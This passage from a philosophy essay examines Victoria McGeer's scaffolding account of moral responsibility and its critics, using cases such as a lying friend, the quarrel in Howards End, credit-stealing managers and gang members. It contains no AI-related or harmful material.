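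McGeer replies that this objection treats a capacity as something a person either has or lacks at a given moment. In *Scaffolding Agency*, she calls the capacity to respond to moral reasons "inter-temporal". When Carl lies, he only needs to be "sensitizable" to the kind of reason he is ignoring, partly through blame that comes after the act. She notes that Nicole Vincent has also criticized assessing people's capacities at a single moment, though Vincent does not treat those capacities as developing. McGeer gives the same answer in *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* (2024), where she describes such capacities as "inherently dynamic".

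Some facts about a person at a given time depend on a longer stretch of her life. Whether a woman typing at noon is writing a novel depends on what she has already written and what she means to write next. But even if she is writing one, nobody can read it yet. Similarly, Carl may be developing honesty without being able to be honest today.

It would be worse for McGeer if the capacity literally included the later exchanges. Suppose the person Carl deceived never finds out, and nobody ever blames Carl. It would be strange if this made him less responsible for the lie. McGeer avoids this result because Carl is sensitizable whether or not anyone later blames him. But then he is a fit target because of a fact about him at the time of the lie, and it no longer helps to say that the capacity extends over time. That fact is also about what he could become, which was the objector's complaint.

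McGeer could instead distinguish being fit to be held responsible from being to blame for a particular act. Carl's susceptibility to blame would determine whether he is fit, and his ability at the time would help determine how much he is to blame for this lie. This distinction seems sensible, but if Carl is to blame only if he could have told the truth when he lied, the problem of unexplained failure returns. Otherwise, McGeer has to accept that people can be to blame for acts they could not have avoided when they acted.

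Carl's lie, though, shows that he cares more about money than about the person he is cheating, whereas the tourist's ignorance of French shows nothing about what she thinks of the child. McGeer has some sympathy with philosophers who hold that people are *answerable* for acts that express this kind of attitude, because we can in principle demand that they justify the judgment behind the act. We can ask Carl why he thought it was all right to lie. Watson also allows that an act can reflect badly on someone who lacked the capacity to do better, but he distinguishes this from holding the person accountable. This reply may therefore justify thinking less of Carl for his first lie without justifying everything people do when they resent him.

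Blame for Carl's later lies is easier to justify. By the sixth, five people have explained to him what was wrong with the earlier ones. If he could have listened and didn't bother, he is partly to blame for still being dishonest, much as a doctor who takes a job in Lyon and skips the French classes is to blame for not understanding her patients. People often seem to explain the problem to a newcomer who gives offence once, and resent him if he does it again.

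The timing objection is therefore strongest against blaming people like Carl, who are early in their moral education. Most adults who lie to a friend already have much of the ability they failed to use, so both views can count them as fit targets of blame. But the Scaffolding View was meant to require less than the Indicative View, and blame looks least fair in the cases where it does require less.

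### Assuming what one hopes to create

A second objection is that the view is circular. McGeer says that the reactive attitudes help to "call forth the very thing the attitudes and practices presuppose". But if blame is appropriate only for people who respond to moral reasons, and people come to respond to them only by being blamed, then the first person to blame anyone was wrong to do so.

On McGeer's view, blame presupposes only that a person is susceptible to it, and it builds their responsiveness to reasons. The view is therefore not circular, because blame does not presuppose the capacity it creates.

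However, people who blame often seem to assume more than susceptibility to blame. When the friend tells the liar, "You could have told me the truth," she seems to mean that he was already able to when he lied. If he wasn't, her statement is false, even if hearing it makes him more honest later.

Bernard Williams, from whom McGeer takes the word "proleptic", had his own worry about blame, which was that it may assume a reason the blamed person doesn't have. On his view, as *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley, 2017) explains, someone has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from motivations he already has. The route may involve correcting mistakes or using imagination. A man with no wish to watch birds could have a reason to start if properly imagining what it involves would make him see the point. But if no such route leads the liar to honesty, then on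 Williams's theory he had no reason to be honest, and his friend is blaming him for ignoring a reason he didn't have.

Williams's solution relies on people usually wanting the respect of those they respect. A man who cares little about honesty may still care what his friend thinks of him, so her blame can lead him to see her trust as a reason to be honest. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, examines how wanting another person's respect allows blame to be effective. The mechanism is close to what McGeer and Pettit call sensitivity to audience.

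This partly avoids the falsehood about the past. If the man already valued his friend's respect when he lied, he already had a reason to tell the truth, and she points it out by blaming him. If he began to respect her only later, perhaps because of how she stood up to him, her blame gave him a new reason. Her blame could still do him good, but on Williams's theory she would be wrong to say that he had ignored that reason when he lied.

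Miranda Fricker asks why people have a practice of blaming at all. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), she starts from a paradigm she calls Communicative Blame, in which the wronged person tells the wrongdoer what he did. She argues that its purpose is to bring the two people's moral understanding closer together. She does not think every instance of blame has to communicate something, because the features that best explain a varied practice need not be present every time.

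On Fricker's account, the liar may think that a lie about business is harmless, while his friend thinks it was a betrayal. She need not assume that he already shares her view, since the point of speaking to him is to get him to share it. This answers the charge of circularity more simply than Williams does. But it mainly explains why she speaks up, and does not explain what made him blameworthy before she did.

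This gap is easier to see if the friend resents the lie for years and never mentions it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) say that demands on the person blamed are normal manifestations of blame but lie "downstream from the core", and that whether they occur depends on the circumstances. If they are right, her silent resentment could be as fitting as an angry phone call, even though it cannot teach the man anything. A proleptic theorist can say that resentment exists because it usually leads to exchanges that do teach people. That explains where resentment came from or what it usually does, but not why resenting this man is fitting.

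### Margaret's anger in *Howards End*

Bagley finds it puzzling that blame is both hostile and directed at the wrongdoer, and he wants to explain why it is. If the liar would have seen, had he thought clearly, that his friend's trust mattered more than his reputation, then he made a reasoning mistake, and it would be enough for her to point it out without getting angry. If he would not have seen it however clearly he thought, then there is no use appealing to him, and she might as well give up on him.

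Bagley answers that there may be no fact about what the man would conclude. The man values both his friend and looking successful, and he could reason soundly from these values to putting either one first. His friend's blame is partly a demand that he put her first. She has reason to care how he responds because he could come to meet that demand from what he already values, and reason to be hostile because he could also fail to meet it. Bagley defines blame as proleptic when the target's ability to meet the demand may depend on the blame itself and the nature of the blame reflects this.

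His main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband Henry to let her and her sister Helen spend Helen's last night in England together at Howards End, a house his first wife loved. He refuses because Helen has had a lover, although he was unfaithful to his first wife. Margaret seizes his hands and shouts at him to see the connection. He accuses her of blackmail. She lets go, and when she next sees him she gives back his keys and tells him she intends to leave.

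Bagley points out that Margaret has stopped being angry by the time she decides to leave. While she was shouting, she still cared whether Henry would recognize what he had done. Bagley thinks Henry's values were not yet settled at that point, and that Henry's reply settled them.

De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, agrees that Margaret is giving Henry an opportunity to respond but doubts that an open question could make her hostile. Being ready to oppose Henry if he refuses is different from opposing him. De Mesel would oppose you if you hurt his daughter, but the possibility that you might does not justify hostility towards you now. Margaret also doesn't sound uncertain when she calls Henry "stupid, hypocritical, cruel". De Mesel thinks she is hostile because she *believes* that his values make a relationship with him impossible. But because she cares about him, she wants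 to be certain before she leaves, so Henry can still answer her accusation.

De Mesel seems right about Margaret's tone. Her hostility is easier to understand if she thinks something is wrong with Henry than if she thinks something might be. But blame has a smaller role in De Mesel's version. If Henry's values were already fixed, Margaret's outburst would help her find out what they were, whereas on Bagley's account it might help to change them. Bagley's account is therefore closer to McGeer's.

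Bagley and De Mesel still require more of the wrongdoer than McGeer does. Bagley requires that Henry already have some way to recognize what he did. De Mesel says that Margaret's hostility has a basis because Henry *refused* to see the connection, and that the case would be different if he had been unable to. McGeer would allow people to blame Carl even if he had no way to recognize what he did when he lied, provided that their blame could give him one. She can answer the charge of circularity in his case because he is susceptible to blame before anyone blames him. But hostility towards him would be harder to justify on Bagley's and De Mesel's accounts.

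### Deserving feedback

McGeer thinks the Indicative View fails to satisfy Strawson's pessimist because it cannot show that people really deserve blame, so her own view needs to show this. She says philosophers have asked the wrong question by focusing on whether an agent could have avoided a single past act. She focuses on the person instead, and asks whether people who can become more responsive to moral reasons deserve "the feedback they need from us" to develop and sustain that capacity. She thinks they do, and that we fail to respect them as persons if we don't provide it.

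This is partly true to experience. Bagley observes that when people we care about respond to our wrongs with gentle guidance or resigned acceptance, we tend to feel shut out, as if they did not respect us enough to make demands of us. The liar might well prefer that his friend shout at him rather than smile and say that she had expected no better.

But "deserve" has two senses here. A hungry child deserves a meal, and a student deserves comments on her essay. Each is owed something good, whether or not they have done anything to merit it. When the friend says that the man deserves her resentment, she means that he merits it because he lied to her. Someone could accept that we owe one another moral feedback and still deny that anyone deserves blame in the second sense, which is the one that worried the pessimist.

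The two kinds of desert differ in whether they can be waived. People can usually decline a benefit they are owed, so the student may tell her tutor not to bother with the comments. The liar still deserves blame even if he tells his friend he doesn't want her feedback. The amounts can also differ. Suppose two men tell the same lie for the same reason, and one learns his lesson from a raised eyebrow while the other needs an hour of argument. If they deserve whatever feedback they need, the second deserves far more than the first. Most people would say they deserve the same, since they did the same thing.

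A third difference is that innocent people need feedback too. McGeer has a fairly good reply, though she does not spell it out. Feedback has to be accurate to make anyone more responsive to reasons. Telling an honest man that he has betrayed you would mislead him about what he did, so he doesn't deserve that feedback. The liar deserves to hear that he did wrong because he did. This connects desert to the act again, at least for the content of the feedback. It does not explain why the feedback should be angry, or why it would be fitting for the liar to suffer when he receives it.

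McGeer concedes that this is not the "austere metaphysical notion" of desert that pessimists have in mind, but she considers it substantial. She thinks it is hopeless to try to satisfy someone who identifies desert with an unconditioned power to choose, but that more sensible pessimists might settle for less. A referee for the journal suggested instead dropping the desert test if a theory's other virtues outweighed its failure to pass. That may be more straightforward. McGeer could then say that people are owed moral feedback without calling this a kind of desert that the pessimist should recognize. But she would lose her main objection to the Indicative View, which is that it fails the same test.

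Psychologists disagree about whether ordinary people's judgments of desert are purely backward-looking. McGeer suggests asking instead whether those judgments depend on seeing an act as a one-off or as a sign of what the person will keep doing unless someone intervenes. If people thought a lie deserved much less blame when it was plainly out of character, this would give her reframing some support, though it would not show that their judgments were right.

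### Whether an unlucky wrongdoer deserves censure

McGeer and Pettit's argument about injunctions connects blame with the act more directly. They hold that the friend censures the man for ignoring a demand he could have been urged to meet, even if he ignored it by chance on that occasion.

If a hundred people each have a 90% chance of telling a friend the truth in an awkward conversation, about ten of them will lie. The example assumes that only luck separates those ten from the other ninety, and that all hundred have the same 10% chance of lying next time. A reminder to be honest would help them all equally, but their friends will criticize only the ten who lied.

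The injunction argument explains this well. People ask their friends to tell the truth, not to be truthful on average, so a friend who lies has failed to do what was asked, however reliable he usually is. But explaining why a practice ignores luck doesn't show that the unlucky deserve how it treats them. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one, though Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that she was not morally at fault. The court could have good reasons for such a rule, such as drivers' insurance, without supposing that beginners deserve to pay.

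McGeer might answer that we rarely know that only luck separates two people, and that a lie is evidence that someone needs feedback. Suppose half of the people in a town tell the truth with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. If we know only that a man has lied once, the chance that he belongs to the less honest half rises from one in two to five in six, because that half tells 50 of every 60 lies. So it makes sense to direct our feedback at people who have lied. But an accurate personality test could give us the same evidence about someone who had not lied yet, and nobody would think he already deserved blame for lying.

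McGeer and Pettit need a further premise to get from the injunction to the claim that people deserve blame. The premise might be that when someone ignores a fair demand, and urging can help people avoid that kind of failure, the person he wronged is entitled to complain to him and he has no right to be spared the complaint. This seems plausible to me as a claim about complaints, but a pessimist could still doubt that it establishes desert.

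The scaffolding view is harder to accept for harsher forms of blame. A man who had one unlucky lapse has little reason to object if his friend tells him that he let her down, but he might reasonably object if she set out to ruin him.

### From what is valuable to what people are owed

Manuel Vargas, who also justifies blame by its effects, is more willing than McGeer to revise what people ordinarily think about responsibility. McCormick (2013) says in *Towards a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility* that a revisionist like Vargas has to show that important parts of our ordinary concept are implausible, explain why we should revise the concept rather than abandon it, and say what we ought to think instead. On the last point, Vargas argues that praising and blaming people promotes a valuable form of agency.

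McCormick objects that we can't infer from this how we ought to treat anyone. A tax on sugary drinks might make a country healthier, but it would not follow that people who drink lemonade deserve to pay more. Similarly, sensitivity to moral considerations may be valuable, and blame may help people develop it, but it would not follow that this particular man deserves his friend's resentment. She calls this the *normativity-anchoring problem*.

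Vargas can reply that he is justifying the practice as a whole, and that its norms determine whom the friend should blame. But a critic can ask why norms with good overall effects should settle what one person may do to another. Most philosophers could answer by appealing to our considered intuitions about who deserves what. McCormick thinks revisionists cannot give this answer, because they hold that we lack good reason to think such intuitions ever reveal what responsibility is.

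Her own solution is to trust widespread judgments about concrete cases that arouse strong emotion more than other intuitions. McGeer can accept this more easily than Vargas can, since she already tests theories against our sense of desert. But it might not help McGeer much, because many people who hear about a cruel murder judge that the murderer deserves to suffer for *that act*, and she wants to revise both parts of this judgment.

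In *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (2019), Anneli Jefferson agrees with Vargas that the effects of our practices justify them, but tries to improve on his account of who is responsible. Vargas explains what a responsible agent is without reference to those effects. Jefferson instead defines responsible agents as those who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible, which is very close to McGeer's requirement.

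Jefferson's definition has a clear advantage for someone who justifies blame by its results, because it counts people as responsible only if blame can help them. On Vargas's account, a person could be a responsible agent even if blame would do nothing for them, so the benefits might all go to other people. Jefferson also avoids a problem with cruder theories, which make blame appropriate whenever it changes behaviour. Those theories would make it appropriate to blame a dog that can be scared off the sofa, whereas hers would not, because scaring the dog does not develop its moral agency.

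This narrows McCormick's gap but doesn't close it. If blame can benefit the liar as well as everyone else, he has less reason to complain that his friend is using him. But people can benefit from treatment they don't deserve, and a man who has done nothing wrong might become a better person after a scolding. Jefferson defines who is fit to be held responsible, but like McGeer, she still needs the norms of the practice to determine what they are to blame for.

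Queloz raises a different problem for theories that justify blame by its function. He argues that blame works because people take the moral reasons for it seriously, and that an instrumental justification undercuts the authority of those reasons. He calls this the "alienation effect". If the friend came to think she was entitled to resent the man only because resentment improves people, she might start to see the betrayal as irrelevant, and her complaint would then probably move him less.

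Queloz prefers to use the function of blame to explain why we have the practice, and to justify particular acts of blame by ordinary moral reasons. McGeer can accept much of this, since she already separates the purpose of the practice from the friend's reason for resenting the lie. But if ordinary moral reasons justify the blame, then the man deserves it because he lied without an excuse. The benefits of feedback are no part of why he deserves it, so McGeer would not need to reframe desert.

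### What happens to retribution

Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, and that this is a reason to punish them even if nobody benefits. McGeer says in a note to *Scaffolding Agency* that her view "undermines any rationale for retributive blame and/or punishment". She does not argue for this there and refers readers to other work, including a paper with Friederike Funk. The argument might be that wrongdoers deserve only feedback that helps them respond to moral reasons, so they do not deserve suffering that has no such effect.

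A retributivist may say that a man who committed a serious assault thirty years ago still deserves to go to prison, even if he has long understood what he did, is deeply sorry, and has not hurt anyone since. On McGeer's view, prison would give him little or nothing he needs, although he might still owe his victim an apology and need other people to help him keep to his standards.

However, "undermines" seems too strong. McGeer's account of desert does not support retribution, but a retributivist can agree that people develop moral responsiveness with one another's help and still hold that, once they have it, they deserve to suffer for serious wrongs. Nothing in her account of the capacity rules this out. To rule it out, she would have to show that there is no other kind of desert.

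The problem of unexplained failure gives her the start of such an argument. If chance often explains why a capable person did wrong on one occasion and not another, it is hard to believe that he deserves years of suffering for it. An injunction may entitle the victim to complain, but it does not obviously entitle a court to make the offender suffer for its own sake. This argument would challenge even retributivists who reject the Scaffolding View. They could respond, as critics of McGeer and Pettit can, that a man who attacks someone out of malice deserves punishment for the malice, whatever part chance played in his acting on it.

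Giving up retribution would also create a problem that McGeer needs to address, because desert limits punishment as well as justifying it. Many people who don't want offenders to suffer for its own sake still think it wrong to punish a shoplifter for ten years, even if it would take ten years to change him. If he deserves whatever feedback he needs, desert no longer limits how long his punishment can last. McGeer can insist that punishment must address him as a person, which would rule out drugging him or breaking his will. But confining him for ten years of patient moral conversation would meet that condition and still be far too much punishment for shoplifting.

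## Whether responding to blame is responding to moral reasons

McGeer thinks wrongdoers deserve blame as feedback because it helps them become more responsive to moral reasons. If blame mostly teaches people how to stay out of trouble, it is much less clear that anyone deserves it.

In *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023), Dane Leigh Gogoshin asks whether someone susceptible to blame in the way McGeer requires will end up doing the right things for the wrong reasons. She grants that McGeer has a sophisticated answer, which respects how much people learn about morality from one another and how fragile their moral motivation is. But she thinks the answer fails because McGeer redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit our practice of blaming people, and so overlooks a "genuine" sensitivity that people also have.

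Gogoshin develops the contrast in her dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy* (2025). *Moral autonomy* requires a direct sensitivity to moral considerations, so that a person does the right thing because of what makes it right and not because others would blame her otherwise. According to Gogoshin, praise and blame directly target our "social-prudential sensitivities", which seem to include our concern for our standing with other people and for what we would lose with it. These sensitivities can lead us astray. A person may apologize and change his behaviour without grasping what made the blame fitting. Some audiences blame people for doing right, so acting well means defying them. Blame can also draw a person's attention away from moral considerations and towards itself.

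Gogoshin thinks nobody could respond to the full range of moral considerations without being sensitive to praise and blame. So she and McGeer agree that people need feedback, but they disagree about whether responding to it is already a way of responding to moral reasons.

### Two managers who apologize

Suppose Nora and Paul manage teams in the same company, and each presents a junior colleague's work to the directors as their own. The juniors find out, the whole office is angry, and both managers apologize. From then on, both credit the people who did the work. Nora changed because she sees that she took credit that belonged to her colleague, while Paul changed because he hates being unpopular.

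Nora and Paul may behave identically in front of the office for years, but they would behave differently in other situations. Each sometimes writes a confidential report that the juniors will never read. Nora names the juniors there too, while Paul probably doesn't. Nora is also likely to see that it would be wrong to let a junior take the blame for a mistake Nora made, even though nobody has complained about that. Paul may have to be told, because he has learned only what the office objects to.

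The clearest test would be a case where a new director thinks that naming juniors makes managers look weak, and the staff begin to mock the habit to please him. The motive that first led Paul to adopt the habit would then give him a reason to drop it.

As with Ann and Ben in the shop, no one can tell Nora and Paul apart by watching them in company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nora names her juniors in 90% of her confidential reports and Paul names his in 30%. Someone who initially thought a manager equally likely to be like Nora or like Paul could be about 96% sure the manager was like Nora after reading three reports that all named the juniors. But the juniors don't see the reports, so as far as they can tell, their anger has worked equally well on both managers.

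McGeer would not count Paul as a success, because the office has merely deterred him. If Gogoshin's challenge were only that people like Paul exist, McGeer could accept that blame sometimes fails. How often blame produces people like Paul is an empirical question.

The disagreement is sharper about a third manager, Ruth. When her colleagues are around, or she thinks of them, she notices how much work her junior did, and it seems wrong to her not to mention it. When she has worked alone for a while, she forgets. McGeer and Pettit would count her as responsive to reasons, with some help from her audience. Gogoshin presumably would not count this as genuine sensitivity, since she wants people to respond to moral considerations "without reference to any audience's reactive feedback".

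McGeer and Pettit seem right about Ruth, at least while she remembers. A nurse who needs a checklist to remember to wash her hands may still wash them for her patients' sake. But Ruth shares one weakness with Paul. If her colleagues stopped caring who did the work, she might stop noticing.

### What McGeer and Pettit can reply

People seldom respect someone who behaves well only to win their respect, so Paul's colleagues would think little better of him if they knew why he had changed. McGeer and Pettit could therefore say that he can win back his standing only by appearing to care about what he owes his juniors, and that the easiest way to keep up that appearance may be to start caring. If he did start caring, Gogoshin would have no obvious reason to object. Moral autonomy depends on the reasons someone acts on now, and Paul could come to act on good ones even if he began by wanting to be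 liked.

This reply works best for close relationships. A wife sees her husband when he is tired, bored or off guard, and after twenty years he would find it hard to mislead her about what matters to him. Paul's colleagues see him mainly in meetings, where he may find it easier to pretend he has changed than to change.

McGeer and Pettit also make their view harder to defend by treating blame as a sanction. As Holroyd explains, they think blame carries out a threat implied in our exhortations to one another, which she sums up as "attend to reasons or else". They can reply that Paul has not done what the threat requires, because he attends to his reputation instead. But his colleagues can punish only the failures they see, so the threat also gives him a reason not to get caught. Holroyd doubts this part of their account and thinks the rest can stand without it. Dropping it would help them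 a little in answering Gogoshin. But most people dislike being resented whether or not anyone means it as a penalty, so Paul would still have his bad reason to behave well.

McGeer and Pettit could also reply that their account covers only *authorized* audiences. If Paul cares what his colleagues think only because they can make his life unpleasant, and not because he accepts their judgment, they are not an authorized audience for him. His change of behaviour is therefore not an example of the process McGeer and Pettit describe.

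Suppose instead that Paul sincerely trusts his colleagues' judgment and names his juniors because everyone he respects says he should. He would stop if they told him it was unnecessary. This Paul is not calculating, but he still hasn't understood what he took from his colleague. A newcomer to the company may be wise to defer to others and follow its customs before she sees the point of them, but whether this brings her closer to the moral reasons depends on whom she defers to.

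The best reply to the charge of conformity is that the blamed person can contest the blame, as the man who had lied to keep a secret did. But to contest blame for good reasons, a person has to weigh the moral considerations himself and trust his own judgment over his audience's. Nora could do this. The calculating Paul would dispute the blame only if he expected somebody to take his side, and the deferential Paul would probably assume that his colleagues were right. So the reply relies on the direct sensitivity to reasons that Gogoshin thinks McGeer has overlooked. McGeer and Pettit can accept this, because direct responsiveness to reasons was always part of their account. But McGeer's minimal requirement mentions only susceptibility to other people's attitudes, so it seems to leave out something she needs for these exchanges to correct the blamer's mistakes as well as the wrongdoer's.

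### Accepting a gap

Gogoshin would rather accept a gap between our practices of holding people responsible and genuine moral sensitivity. She agrees with McGeer that susceptibility to these practices makes someone a responsible agent and makes it appropriate to hold him responsible. But she thinks the practices are best suited to getting people to comply with norms, a useful effect that philosophers including Hobbes, Hume, Adam Smith and Mill have noticed. On this view, Nora and Paul are both responsible agents, but only Nora shows moral autonomy.

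Gogoshin says McGeer's redefinition is unwarranted and has drawbacks. One is presumably that it becomes harder to say what Paul lacks if responding to blame already counts as responding to moral reasons.

Gogoshin's alternative also has a drawback. McGeer's answer to Strawson's pessimist was that people deserve help in becoming responsive to moral reasons. It is less obvious that they deserve help in complying with norms, and if compliance justifies blame, we are close to the optimist's original position. Gogoshin may not mind, since she thinks we ought to care more about moral autonomy than about responsibility. But the social usefulness of compliance doesn't settle the friend's question of whether she is being fair to the liar.

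### Gangs and online forums

In *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents*, Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd (2025) look at audiences that make people worse. They draw on research about how humans and other animals use their surroundings to do things they could not do alone, as a spider uses its web. *Hostile scaffolding*, such as a casino designed to keep gamblers playing, serves other people's interests at the user's expense. But Jefferson and colleagues are mainly interested in how a social group can make its members less responsive to moral reasons, even if the members profit from belonging to it.

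They think audiences normally contribute to moral agency by informing people about what is right and motivating them to do it. If a boy pulls a classmate's hair, his teacher may glare at him and ask how he would feel if someone pulled his. He learns to watch for signs that he is hurting someone, and to feel bad when he sees them. But a group with bad values can inform and motivate people just as effectively.

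The first example is the American street gang. Gangs have rules, meetings and punishments, and they often beat new members as an initiation and sometimes beat those who leave. Members tend to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, which they must avenge. They may have to steal for the gang but must not steal from one another. So they still treat one another's interests as reasons but come to disregard the interests of certain outsiders. Jefferson and colleagues compare this with psychopathy, where the insensitivity comes from within the person. In a gang, the insensitivity is selective, and other members keep reinforcing it.

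A gang member who fails to avenge a friend could go through every stage of McGeer's first exchange. The other members reproach him, he is ashamed, he promises to do better, and they forgive him and tell him they know he will. He may experience this as moral address. He comes away more sensitive to what his audience demands and less sensitive to the reasons against attacking people.

Their second example is online communities of incels, or "involuntary celibates". These are mostly young men who discuss their failure to find partners and often encourage one another's hatred of women, whom some of them call "femoids". In one survey, 69.9% of incels said they felt a sense of belonging in their community, and 74.6% said they felt understood there. Jefferson and colleagues argue that gangs damage people's responsiveness to reasons more than incel communities do. Gangs recruit their members, are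 hard to leave and can take over most of a member's life. Incels usually seek out the forums themselves, often anonymously, and most also hear from relatives, teachers or colleagues with other values.

The evidence that the forums make men worse is fairly weak. Jefferson and colleagues cite research by Whittaker, Costello and Thomas, which found that sexist ideology and poor mental health predicted harm much better than involvement in the community did. The forums may largely attract men who already think this way. A similar doubt arises about gangs. Members who identify strongly with a gang tend to have belonged to it for longer, and this correlation does not show which causes which. But the criminologists whom Jefferson and colleagues cite think that gang life leads members to commit violence they would not normally commit, and the case against gangs as moral audiences seems much stronger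 than the case against the forums.

### Whether a gang member is responsible

Danny, a seventeen-year-old gang member, beats up a boy from a rival gang. Everyone whose judgment he accepts approves.

On Vargas's circumstantialism, Danny's surroundings may prevent him from being a responsible agent when he deals with rivals. As Holroyd explains, Vargas decides how sensitive to moral considerations a responsible agent must be by asking which standard, if it governed our practice, would best foster people who recognize and respond to such considerations. So Danny could count as responsible even if blaming him would do no good, provided that a general practice of holding people in his position responsible would make people more sensitive to moral considerations overall. Whether it would is an empirical question, and Holroyd doubts that anyone can answer such questions by reflection alone.

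Holroyd's own view, scaffolded responsiveness, makes it easier to count Danny as responsible, provided his audience includes people he might come to listen to, such as a teacher or the other boy's mother. She also quotes the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, who warns that excusing moral ignorance "precludes the social growth of moral knowledge". If everyone outside the gang excuses Danny, he may never hear from anyone who thinks what he did was wrong.

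Unlike Bert, the philosopher who wrote "he" for everyone and had hardly met the objection to it, Danny knows that most people condemn beatings and discounts what they think. This is a problem for McGeer and Pettit, who explain blame as censure for ignoring an injunction from an audience whose judgment the wrongdoer accepts. Danny accepts only the gang's judgment, and the gang never told him to leave the boy alone. If only the audience he actually accepts matters, he has escaped blame by refusing to listen to anyone who would blame him.

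Holroyd traces this problem to an ambiguity in "authorized" audience, which could mean the people someone does treat as a moral guide or the people he *should* treat as one. On the second reading, Danny has ignored an injunction, since he should have listened to people outside the gang. But McGeer and Pettit would then need a way to tell whom he should listen to.

Jefferson and colleagues take a more moderate view. Gang members know that the wider society condemns their violence, so they do not lose all responsibility for it. But some may lack what David Brink calls a "fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing", which would make them less responsible. Sifferd has argued elsewhere that gang members should have a partial excuse in criminal law. Most incels' responsibility would be reduced little or not at all, because they have other sources of moral feedback. A gang member may respond well to moral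 reasons at home with his parents and siblings, and be fully responsible there.

This verdict seems about right, but it depends on how hard it was for Danny to do better at the time, which is the usual test for blame. McGeer's susceptibility requirement gives a different result. Many gang members leave as they grow older, marry or have children, which suggests that people outside the gang could have influenced them. If Danny is like them, the requirement makes him a fit target of blame now, no matter how little chance he had to see the beating as wrong.

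### Where the standard comes from

McGeer needs to explain why the gang's feedback is worse than the teacher's, and her comparison between moral skill and speaking a language does not help. In *Scaffolding Agency*, she says that a language community cannot be collectively wrong about which sentences are grammatical, because its norms determine what counts as grammatical. So when fluent speakers agree on a correction, it brings the learner closer to speaking correctly almost by definition. Moral feedback is not guaranteed to bring people closer to what is right unless a community's norms also determine what is right, and McGeer does not want to say that, because she wants people to track the reasons there really are.

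McGeer could draw part of a standard for judging audiences from her view of blame as an exchange in which either party may turn out to be wrong. A gang may discourage its members from contact with people whose values would threaten its authority, and it probably won't discuss the matter patiently with a member who defends a rival. So McGeer can say that the gang's feedback lacks the openness that makes blame a good way to learn. This standard rules out some of the worst audiences, but people can argue freely with one another and still agree on something terrible, especially when everyone who would object is outside the group.

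The obvious remedy is to include those people in the audience. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* recommends that we choose our audiences carefully and pay special attention to people whom our actions may harm. Danny would then have to listen to the boy he beat up. This is good advice, and he could follow it without first settling what morality requires, but it cannot be the whole standard. An accountant who exposes her colleagues' fraud harms them, but she should not give their complaints much weight. She already needs some idea of who is in the right to know that.

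Jefferson and colleagues add that gang members reason badly because they apply their principles inconsistently, condemning violence against one another but approving of the same violence against outsiders. Most gang members could probably learn something from this criticism. But a member might become consistent by accepting that his rivals are as entitled to attack him as he is to attack them, which would make him no less dangerous. Jefferson and colleagues also mention the high rate of early death among gang members, which gives Danny a prudential reason to leave rather than a moral one.

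They ultimately rely on objective moral reasons that apply to everyone. Without a binding standard, they say, we would have no grounds for holding people responsible for violating principles that only their critics accept. They concede that the critics may be mistaken about what the standard is, but think anybody who holds others responsible has to rely on some values.

So the theory takes its standard for what counts as a moral reason from elsewhere. This is a weak objection by itself, since the Indicative View does the same. A theory of who can respond to moral reasons need not say what those reasons are, just as a theory of how children learn arithmetic need not prove that seven and five make twelve.

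The borrowing matters more when McGeer justifies the practice of blame. She says that blame makes people more responsive to moral reasons, but whether a particular community's practice does so depends on which moral reasons there are. Her justification may therefore apply to one community's practice and not to another's, and we can't tell which without making our own moral judgments. Holroyd acknowledges this and recommends an *ameliorative* approach, which starts by asking what purposes a concept of responsibility ought to serve and then argues that those purposes are legitimate. If a gang leader says that blame ought to make people loyal, we would have to argue with him about loyalty and violence, and a theory of responsibility would not settle that argument.

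## Blaming the dead, the defiant, children and people with psychopathy

Danny ignores everyone outside his gang, but someone he respects may get through to him one day. Other wrongdoers are harder to reach, because they have died or have heard reproaches for years without changing. If blame exists to help people respond to moral reasons, it is unclear why anyone should blame them. A referee raised this worry with McGeer, who sketches an answer in a long note to *Scaffolding Agency*.

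### Able to respond, and in a position to

Her answer starts from evolution. Human beings cooperate by following norms, and she thinks natural selection shaped emotions such as resentment because they directly elicited better behaviour from other people. She calls this the primary function of blame and infers that blame is appropriate only to the extent that it is apt to serve that function. It seems to her that the target must therefore be capable of responding suitably to the blamer's demand, and that his connection with the blamer must put him in a position to do so.

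The friend's resentment of the liar meets both conditions, since he can take in what she says and she can say it to him. If he had died before she found out, her resentment would fail the second condition.

The function of blame may not determine when blame is appropriate. Fear presumably evolved because it helps animals escape danger, but a passenger's fear in a falling aeroplane is appropriate because the danger is real, even though fear can't help her. Resentment of a dead man may likewise be appropriate because he really did lie. McGeer could reply that we can still learn from fear's function what fear is about, and from blame's function that blame is about people who can respond to demands. But this reply supports her first condition better than her second.

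### People who won't listen

Some wrongdoers shift responsibility onto other people or bad luck, perhaps most of all when somebody blames them. McGeer still counts them as appropriate targets of blame, because her first condition is "not a success condition". It requires only that a person have the psychological equipment to become sensitive to the demand. She exempts people only on good evidence of a psychological, and ultimately neurological, disorder.

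She does not explain in the note why the bar should be so high, but one reason may be that failure is weak evidence of incapacity. Suppose that a stubborn man has a one in twenty chance of changing each time someone seriously confronts him. There is about a 60% chance that the first ten attempts will all fail. If we initially thought he was equally likely to be stubborn in this way or completely unreachable, ten failures should make us only about 63% sure that he was unreachable. After fifty failures, we should be about 93% sure, even without a diagnosis.

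How high we should set the bar also depends on what blame will do to the person blamed. If we exempt a man who could have changed, we deprive him of criticism he could have used and treat him as someone to manage. Blaming a man who could not have changed means resenting him for something he can't help. That matters little if the blame is a sharp word, but a great deal if he loses his family or his liberty because of it.

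McGeer leaves open how to express blame to such people, though she largely agrees with the therapeutic approach of Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who writes about clinical practice. But she disagrees with Pickard's view that angry blame is essentially retributive.

### When the wrongdoer is dead

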